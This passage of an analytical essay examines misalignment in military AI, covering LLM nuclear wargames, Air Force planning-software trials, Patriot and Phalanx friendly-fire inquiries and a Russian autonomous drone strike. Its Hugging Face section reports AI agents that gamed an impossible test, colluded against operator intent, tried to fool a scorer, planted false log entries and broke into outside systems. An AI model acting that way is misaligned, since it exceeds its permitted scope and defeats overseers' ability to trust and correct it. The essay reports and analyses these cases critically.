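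Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in the Taiwan game. They recruited 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds, who played in 48 teams. Each language model wrote the discussion and decisions of a simulated team, in 80 games for each version of the set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

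The models were sometimes more cautious than the experts. All three were more likely to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI-enabled weapon do the targeting. In the second half of the game, after the President has used that weapon and it has misfired, causing Chinese casualties, all three models were more likely than the experts to step up defence production. The researchers designed the game to have no best answer, so a choice that differs from the experts' isn't necessarily a mistake, but the differences suggest that an experienced staff would have rejected some of the models' choices.

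The simulated advisers also argued less than a human staff would have. They made short statements and rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted when the researchers told the models that players had to reach agreement through discussion. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a higher-stakes scenario. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played games in which each side led a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions in words, but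 not the numbers Payne used to rank them.

Whether a scenario had a deadline made a large difference to the results. The wins and losses below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Deadline games (won–lost) | Share of all its games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
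| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but never chose any. The closest any model came to accommodation was returning to the starting line, in about 7% of its moves.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It went no further than nuclear posturing in a typical open-ended game, but went beyond threatening a strategic nuclear strike in a typical deadline game. It lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with a deadline. The sample is small, but if those six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, GPT-5.2 would have lost all four open-ended games only about 3% of the time.

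### Different ends, bad means and misreadings

Payne suggests that in open-ended games GPT-5.2 pursued a different goal from the one he had in mind. He assumed that a leader would seek the security of the state, but didn't write this into the game explicitly. In GPT-5.2's reasoning, the objective was to win back territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment", and it kept choosing restraint as it lost. Payne hypothesizes that human raters had rewarded peaceable language so consistently that the model came to treat de-escalation as valuable in itself. He can't confirm this because only OpenAI knows the details of the training.

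Whether that counts as misalignment depends on the user. A lost province counted as a defeat in the game, but a real president might well give up a province to avoid a nuclear war. GPT-5.2 would have served that president best in the games it lost. He would have more reason to worry about the deadline games, because a government that had tested the model only in open-ended crises would have approved it as a cautious adviser, then found that it behaved very differently when time ran short.

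The nuclear strikes are a clearer example of models using means that their users would reject. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet the models discussed tactical strikes mostly as a practical option. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception because it tried to limit its strikes to military targets.

Some of the worst outcomes came from misreading the opponent. In one game, Claude was pursuing territory, which was the game's objective, and held a large lead on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following it up, so Claude inferred that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening and predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won.

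Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and disclosed this only to that model. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and Payne's main text attributes the other two cases to accidents that raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum, but several of his footnotes describe those two moves as GPT-5.2's own choice. The main text is probably right, because it gives the original choices and discusses them at length. The two cases would then be more like mechanical faults than misalignment, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen a large nuclear campaign in one of them.

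These explanations rely partly on the reasons the models wrote for their decisions. A model's stated reasoning is also generated text and may not have caused the decision it accompanies, so the model's moves are firmer evidence.

### Do prompts and games tell us anything?

A critic can fairly object that researchers get the behaviour they ask for, and Payne's transcripts lend this some support. In one scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude quoted that line in its reasoning as grounds for pressing its advantage. Payne also concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, though he thinks the deadline is the likelier cause because the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios.

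Rivera and colleagues accept that the wording of their prompts probably affected their results, and warn against treating those results as a forecast of how such systems would generally act. However, they report that varying some of the instructions made no significant difference. They also expect that military users would give a model similar kinds of goals and historical background. Lamparth and colleagues consider sensitivity to instructions a finding in its own right. They add that further training on military data would shift a model's preferences without guaranteeing its behaviour.

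The objection is a good reply to the general claim that language models are warlike, but it is much less reassuring about weapons, because an order to a weapon directed by a language model would itself be a prompt. If a phrase saying that an opportunity is closing determines whether the weapon attacks or holds fire, the officer who writes the order needs to know that.

The other objection is that models may choose differently in a game because nobody dies. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation. When Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing, the results didn't change significantly. This is some evidence that the models' choices don't depend much on whether the prompt calls the situation real.

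Payne points out that intense fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and he thinks models may lack anything with the same effect. If so, experts playing a wargame in safety are a poor guide to how leaders would act in a real crisis, and real stakes might widen the gap between people and models. Payne also suggests that luck may partly explain the eighty years without nuclear use.

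He describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He thinks the scenarios are useful because models can play thousands of games cheaply, provided researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't.

### Machine-made battle plans

In 2025 the US Air Force tested software on work much closer to daily operations. Its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials compared software with human staff at drawing up plans of attack. The tools, which officials call "AI systems" and "algorithms", may or may not have included language models.

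Reports of the plans' quality seem to conflict. After the second trial, in July, a two-star general told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense (2025) calculates that the software was about 400 times faster, but adds that not all of its plans would have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's, and mentions a case in which a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

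The third trial took place in September. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, says in the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best machine solutions were 97% viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

Most of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different things. The 70% and the 97% come from different trials, and the 97% describes only the best machine results. For example, five tools with validity rates of 97, 80, 60, 50 and 40% would fit Ohlund's statement but average about 65%. The human figure of 48% appears to describe typical performance, so comparing it with 97% sets ordinary human results against the best machine results. The software may still have been better than the staff, but these figures don't show by how much.

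Accounts of errors differ in a similar way. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that his team saw no hallucinations (invented facts that a program presents as real), and contrasts this with subtle errors by planning software in other recent Air Force tests. The headline of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* seems to contradict him, but the article probably concerns earlier tests, because it quotes Ohlund after the second trial looking forward to the next experiment.

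Even a low error rate is hard to manage when software produces many solutions. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would fail, and if 97% were valid, nine would. A staff that needs 16 minutes to write three plans can't check 300, so it has to rely on the software to rank them.

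A plan that sends an aircraft further than its fuel allows is a planning error rather than evidence that the software was pursuing a different goal. The validity rates are weak evidence of whether the software is pursuing the commander's goals. A plan could be flyable and still use up every missile on a minor target, which the commander would reject.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, software agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A software agent here is a language model that can use a computer to carry out a task in many steps. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without access to the public internet.

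The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another against OpenAI's intentions and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They gained access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems. According to OpenAI, they also obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

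The test's instructions told each agent to use one particular weakness in its target program and warned that any other approach would fail. Some tasks were accidentally impossible to do this way, 30–40% of them by the test creators' estimate. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they had found how to produce the required answers without doing the work.

Those answers would have earned full marks. But the agents had inferred from a published description of the test that a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify cheats. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one. METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. When the period METR examined ended on 13 July, the agents still hadn't found a general way around the scorer.

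OpenAI describes the agents' actions as an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test. The operator plainly rejected the result, so it meets one condition for misalignment. The condition about a correct picture of the world is more complicated. If the agents had known how the scoring worked, they could have submitted their false answers and stopped. That cheating would still have been misaligned, because they would have been faking the ability OpenAI wanted to measure. The break-in depended largely on a false belief about the scorer, though it might have happened anyway because some agents also hoped to find solutions.

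METR reports that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the shared effort to cheat. Of 533 agents already in contact when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. The version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong describes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out.

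The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had driven about 5% of the agents involved, and an unreleased research model had driven nearly all the rest. The investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. The inquiry didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

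### What carries over to weapons

These agents had no weapons and were being tested on their ability to break into software. For such an agent, moving from an authorised target to an unauthorised one is a smaller step than attacking its operator would be for a drone. The agents could also write their own programs and work for days, while a loitering munition that can only circle, strike or return has no comparable way to improvise.

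The incident can't be used to estimate a failure rate for weapons either, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many with tasks they couldn't complete, and the ones that attacked had found each other first. It also isn't evidence about resistance to a veto, the instrumental goal in the drone story, because no operator tried to stop the agents during the attack. OpenAI didn't connect them with it until 20 July, a week after it ended.

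The case matters more for planning and targeting software, where armed forces used language models during the 2026 Iran campaign. Suppose a commander orders a software agent to confirm the destruction of a missile launcher that has already left the area. An honest agent would report that it can't. An agent trained with rewards for completing tasks may instead look for another way to get the mission marked as a success, and it has more ways to do so if it can reach more systems.

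The test's main rule also resembled the penalties in Hamilton's story. OpenAI warned the agents that they would fail if they used the wrong method but did not make that method impossible, so the agents worked on avoiding detection. A rule of engagement that depends on someone reading a weapon's log afterwards has the same weakness if the weapon's software can alter the log. METR found that agents had planted false entries in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them apparently small tests. Anyone investigating such a weapon would need a record that its software could not write to.

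## Accident investigations of air-defence weapons and torpedoes

When a US Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado bomber in 2003, investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and witnesses from both countries. The weapon's software could not have altered any of this evidence. Evidence like this makes it possible to apply the three-part test for misalignment (set behaviour, correct picture, unwanted result) to weapons that killed people.

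### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Each battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar follows every object it detects as a "track", and software sorts the tracks into classes, including ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's own signal, so it directly threatens the battery. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen.

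According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, Patriot identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal. The radar sends a coded query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile or may have a broken transponder.

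The Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it won't fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He thinks the borrowed logic suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which operates in lower, more crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely.

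When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched it on in 1991 against Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the interception. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on the automatic mode, but he says his argument had no effect.

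### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of a Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The radar queried the track and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

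Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, says that the battery was in a mode that required human approval. The British summary lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but there the word means that the battery had lost contact with its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The investigators thought that a crew who could see it would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

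The inquiry named eight contributory factors, beginning with the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The inquiry concluded that another factor was a fault in the Tornado's transponder that the airmen didn't know about, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. A reply in the encrypted mode, Mode 4, would have prevented the shootdown. The inquiry also faulted the battery for not having loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure in the transponder would probably have disabled both modes.

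The crew's part is harder to judge. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, and the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The US investigation found no negligence and concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry criticised the rules themselves as not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

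Strictly, the Tornado was a case of mistaken perception, because Patriot classified a bomber as an anti-radiation missile. The mistake came from a badly chosen rule, the same kind of fault as the crude gun's speed threshold. Nothing in the inquiry's summary suggests that the radar measured the flight path wrongly, and the transponder was silent. The software applied its criteria to these facts, but the criteria were a poor way to identify a missile attack, so a better radar would have produced the same label.

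### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This step was similar to the "go" signal that would have stopped Hamilton's imaginary drone from firing without its operator's approval.

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the launchers prepared, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. He either didn't know about the mode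 or had forgotten it. Hawley thinks the interceptor then switched on its own seeker, found no missile, and homed in on the nearby F/A-18.

US Central Command gave a different account in its public summary. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two batteries' reports made everyone more confident that it was a missile. That would have been reasonable if the reports were independent, but two radars of the same design, running the same software, can make the same mistake.

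The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's is more detailed, and he led the human-factors study that the Army commissioned afterwards. But in both accounts the system wrongly indicated an approaching ballistic missile, so the shootdown does not meet the test for misalignment. The director would presumably have wanted the battery to fire if the missile had been real.

What the system did still differed from what he meant by his order. The standby setting was a weak safeguard because it protected aircraft only as long as everyone remembered that lifting it would permit a launch. An operator who forgot this could give the "go" signal without realising it.

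The Air Force then barred Patriot from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the change effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### Criteria built for a different war

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot units fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board counted eight interceptions as certain and one as probable. But it considered Patriot's software, displays and largely automatic procedures "a poor match" for the war in Iraq. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, whereas these nine missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition flights.

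Suppose that every real missile meets the criteria for a missile, and so does one friendly flight in 1,000. In an attack with as many missiles as friendly flights, only about one alarm in 1,000 is false. With 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, there are four false alarms for each real one. An engineer who tested the criteria only against mass attacks would therefore see very few false alarms.

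Patriot did far better than in this example, shooting down two aircraft in 41,000 flights. But it fired at so few real missiles that these two aircraft made up 18% of its 11 engagements. The system classified the nine missiles and the F/A-18 as ballistic missiles, so the only target it engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war was the Tornado, which was a false alarm.

In April 2003 the physicist Theodore Postol suggested that Patriot should never fire at aircraft. Iraq's air force was grounded, so there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. His premise was sound, and Patriot had no role against aircraft in that war. But the rule would have saved neither aircraft, because the crews didn't know they were firing at aircraft. Such a rule works only if the software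 can recognise an aircraft.

### Phalanx

The Phalanx gun has a simpler task than Patriot and works much faster, firing 50 rounds a second in its earlier versions. Three incidents involved friendly ships or aircraft.

In the usual account, USS El Paso was practising against a target drone in October 1989 when its Phalanx gun destroyed the drone, tracked the falling wreckage and opened fire again. Rounds hit the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. If that account is right, this is a clear case of misalignment. The gun was tracking a real object that still met its conditions for firing but was no longer a threat. Movement was a poor proxy for danger, and the gun's objective took no account of the ship behind the target. Blocking the gun from firing in that direction would have saved the officer, even if its criteria had stayed the same. The people who ran the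 exercise also contributed to the accident by letting a live gun point towards another ship.

In the second incident, in February 1991 during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile was heading for a group of ships, and the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri, killing nobody. A rule based on closing speed should normally ignore chaff, because it only drifts on the wind. The gun's radar most likely misread the cloud, which would make this a case of mistaken perception caused by a friendly decoy. But as in 1989, the gun also didn't account for what was in its line of fire.

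The third, in June 1996, is the best documented. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021) describes how an American A-6E was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to test the crew's response. The ship's Phalanx gun hit the aircraft instead of the target. Both airmen ejected and survived. The cause turned out to be human error, although people first blamed a mechanical failure in the gun.

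That finding doesn't establish whether a sailor or the gun selected the aircraft. If a sailor locked the gun onto it, the gun hit the object he had selected, and its objective played no part in the accident. If he released the gun too early and it then selected the first object to arrive, its criteria also contributed, because they didn't distinguish a towing aircraft from a towed target. The crew had to make that distinction by timing the release.

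The difficulty of doing that depends on the length of the cable, which the two countries disagreed about. US officials said it was about 2.5 miles long, and a Japanese official said 100 metres. At 340 knots, the target would have passed any point 23 seconds after the aircraft with the longer cable, and about half a second after it with the shorter one. A person has time to release a gun in a 23-second gap, but cannot do so reliably in half a second.

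### A misread screen and a circling torpedo

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the highly automated Aegis combat system, so the case often comes up in discussions of autonomous weapons. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's own data showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But under the stress of a surface battle, crew members reported a military code and a descent towards the ship. The captain believed the aircraft was an Iranian fighter and authorised the missile launch.

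He would certainly have rejected the result if someone had told him what the aircraft was. But he had selected the track, and the missiles' task was to hit it. He wanted the same thing at that moment, so their goal did not diverge from his. The error was in the crew's understanding of the situation.

In October 1944 the American submarine USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship. A gyroscope should have kept it on a straight course, but the torpedo veered left, ran in a circle and hit the Tang's stern. Only nine of the 87 men on board survived. The torpedo could not tell one ship from another, and its designers had set it to run straight, so the cause was a fault, probably in the steering, rather than a goal that diverged from its operators'. The torpedo was lost, so nobody could find out which part had failed.

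| Case | What the system was set to do | What the operator wanted | Main cause | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Label a silent track with a matching flight profile as an anti-radiation missile | Protection from missiles, with friendly aircraft safe | Broad criteria, a failed transponder and a crew trained to trust the label | Poor proxy, in the classifying rule |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Fire at ballistic missiles once a launcher was ready | A second look before firing | A mistaken track | None |
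| Iwo Jima, 1989 | Fire at tracked objects that met its criteria | The drone destroyed, with other ships safe | Falling wreckage still met the criteria, and a ship was behind it | Poor proxy and unrestricted means |
| Missouri, 1991 | Fire at incoming missiles | Protection from the Iraqi missile | Radar probably misread friendly chaff | Unrestricted means, as a secondary cause |
| A-6E, 1996 | Fire at the object it was tracking once released | The towed target hit | Human error | None if the crew picked the aircraft, poor proxy if the gun did |
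| Vincennes, 1988 | Hit the track the captain selected | Defence against a fighter | The crew misread correct data | None |
| Tang, 1944 | Run straight at a Japanese ship | The same | Steering fault | None |

None of these weapons learned from rewards, so goal misgeneralisation could not have occurred.

### How much damage before someone intervenes

Scharre, a defence analyst, assumes that any complex weapon will sometimes attack the wrong target, whatever the reason. He calls the harm it can do before a person stops it the weapon's damage potential. This depends on how destructive each shot is, how quickly the weapon fires, how much ammunition it has, its range, and how long a person takes to notice and correct the failure.

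He compares two existing weapons that attack radars. HARM, an anti-radiation missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had a flaw that made them mistake civilian radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to come across one, though it could still destroy only one. A reusable drone with the same flaw and several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

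A weapon that fires r times a minute and carries m missiles can fire at most the smaller of rt and m wrong shots in the t minutes before anyone corrects it. Suppose a faulty battery fires at a new track every 20 seconds and its crew needs two minutes to understand what is happening. It will fire six times, or four if only four missiles are ready. Forty batteries with the same fault could fire up to 240 times.

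Scharre sees a special danger in software because identical programs may all make exactly the same mistake at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. The Patriot record suggests that shared software alone isn't enough to cause this. About 60 batteries were in the field, but only two incidents occurred, 11 days apart, because the conditions that triggered them were local. A mass failure also needs a trigger that reaches many weapons together, such as a hacked update. For the F-22s that lost their computers, the trigger was the international date line, which they all crossed.

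Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee that mistakes are corrected quickly either. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook returning American fighters for anti-ship missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed another. The U.S. Navy says poor cohesion across the carrier's group contributed to the mistake. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The faulty battery in the example could fire 15 times in five minutes if it had enough missiles.

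Scharre admits that a person in the loop may not prevent the first failure and is mainly useful for limiting the damage that follows. In the Patriot shootdowns, the first failure was already fatal. After the Tornado was shot down, launchers were put on standby as a correction. If Hawley's account is right, the crews' unfamiliarity with that arrangement helped cause the second accident. The damage a weapon could do is a good guide to which weapons need the tightest limits, but it has no bearing on whether a weapon's objective is right. Scharre would count the Tang's torpedo and El Paso's gun in the same way.

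### Were these failures of training?

Hawley explains the 2003 shootdowns mainly in terms of people and organisations. General Michael Vane described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. They can't stay alert for hours while nothing happens, and they lose track of the situation when a machine does most of the work. If a crew lacks the training to question the machine, the system is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

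The Army had made this worse after 1991 by reducing its crews' experience and training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing found some of the skills for tracking friendly aircraft had atrophied because of 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army came to treat success in the drills as proof that a crew was ready, which is another example of the kind of proxy McKean described.

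Simple arithmetic supports Hawley's concern. If the software mislabels one friendly track in 1,000 and the crew independently misses one error in 1,000, only one friendly track in a million stays mislabelled. If the crew always accepts the software's label, the rate is one in 1,000. Such a crew adds nothing to the system's reliability, although the procedures still list it as a safeguard.

Someone who holds this view could say that we don't need misaligned objectives to explain these accidents, because every classifier makes mistakes and a competent crew with a good display would have caught these two. This is mostly right for the F/A-18. The confusion over "ready" was a failure of design and training, and tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles wouldn't have affected the false detection of a ballistic missile.

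It is less convincing for the Tornado. The crew were fully trained by the standards of the time and obeyed their rules. To save the aircraft, they would have had to doubt a symbol that showed they were under attack, within a minute and without a view of the wider airspace. Tighter criteria might have kept the symbol off their screen. Hawley also blames the Army for adopting Safeguard's logic without considering how Patriot's task differed. That criticism applies to the machine's objective as much as to its users.

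The criteria explain why the system presented a friendly aircraft as a target, and the training explains why nobody overruled it. The two explanations compete when an army has to choose where to spend its money. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists both better software for classifying objects and better communications among the changes after the war. Hawley reports that crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's labels. Yet similar mistakes occurred in later tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. That is evidence against relying on training alone, though Hawley would reply that the Army never provided enough of it.

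He doesn't want people to approve every shot. In an attack by many ballistic missiles, operators who supervise too closely would be overwhelmed, and the missiles would get through. An army that can't rely on its crews to catch mistakes in such an attack has to get the criteria right beforehand.

### What the reports leave out

Seven accidents over almost 60 years can't establish how often weapons are misaligned. Even for Patriot in 2003, where the number of flights is known, two shootdowns in 41,000 flights give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. That calculation treats every flight as equally risky, but a bomber descending towards a radar is at higher risk than most.

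Investigators also rarely write reports about harm that nearly happened. Hawley mentions anecdotes of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, but nobody published a count. If Patriot's software mislabelled 50 aircraft in 2003 and crews caught 48 of the errors, the software's criteria were much worse, and the crews much better, than the two shootdowns suggest. Readers can't tell from the available reports whether this happened or the software made only two mistakes.

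Even the best-documented case had several causes. Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister who announced the Tornado findings, said that "no single cause was to blame", according to Hansard (2004). An inquiry can list eight factors without being able to measure how much each contributed. Which factors a report stresses may also depend on who writes it. Central Command's announcement attributed the misidentification to the British aircraft's transponder. The British inquiry accepted that the transponder had failed, but put the American classification criteria first on its list.

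Much of the information needed to test for misalignment is secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and its public summary doesn't give the criteria that the Tornado met. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18. The Washington Post noted that this summary didn't explain how operators had mistaken an aircraft for a faster missile. The British parliament's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* records that the Tornado investigation took 12 months, partly because even Britain, an ally, had difficulty getting American technical data in a format that its systems could use.

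## Reports from recent wars

Most of the public evidence about autonomous weapons and targeting software in the wars since 2023 is journalism. Much of it relies on unnamed officials, or on people with a stake in how well the weapon appears to work. The British inquiry into the Tornado, by contrast, had the aircraft's wreckage, its data recorder and a year to study them.

### The drone at the gas station

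On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone's onboard software had made the final selection of the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators.

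They believe that an operator programs this type of drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station. As the drone gets close, it uses software to find and attack a kind of object the software has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. Both armies already used machine vision widely, but only to keep tracking a target that an operator had chosen.

According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, this drone dropped sharply towards the gas station, struck the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded without hitting a tank.

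The drone was flying in a group of about six, which transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Rzeczpospolita points out that a missing antenna doesn't prove that software chose the target, because a drone can follow a pre-programmed route without one. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the drones, and the code is better evidence. Ukrainian officials say the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so experts could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code showing what kinds of object it would attack.

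The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, which had failed to explode. Their article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so readers must rely on Ukrainian officials for what it contained. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed. Many outlets carried the story, but their reports were based on the same investigation and don't independently confirm it.

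The retellings also differ on what the operators programmed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that they set the drone to destroy the station's propane tanks, whereas in Meduza's account they gave it a destination and the software picked the tanks. This could change the weapon's category under the Pentagon's definitions. The tanks at one gas station are arguably a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. It would not be semi-autonomous if its targets were any propane tanks it found on arrival, because those are a general class.

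On either account, the drone most likely crashed because it carried out its users' wishes badly. It seems to have been heading for a tank and failed to get around a building. That is a failure of steering or perception, and nothing published suggests that the drone was aiming for the building.

The last part of the test for misalignment is whether the operators would have rejected the result. They presumably wanted the tanks destroyed, so they would have been disappointed. But blowing up propane tanks at a city gas station would have endangered the same people, and there is no sign that the operators wanted to spare them. If they did not want to, the deaths are more evidence of the operators' priorities than of a gap between those priorities and the drone's behavior.

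Meduza's account includes no response from the Russian military. Nvidia confirmed to The New York Times that the photographed device was its product, and said it makes the computer for civilian uses and doesn't sell it in Russia. Ukraine has been testing its own autonomous drones against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Digital Trends reports that the former defence minister said those tests had killed no civilians.

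### Ten drones near Bakhmut

At a Ukrainian embassy press event in June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described an earlier test in which ten drones hunted Russian soldiers without a human in the loop. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* relays the details from New Scientist's report.

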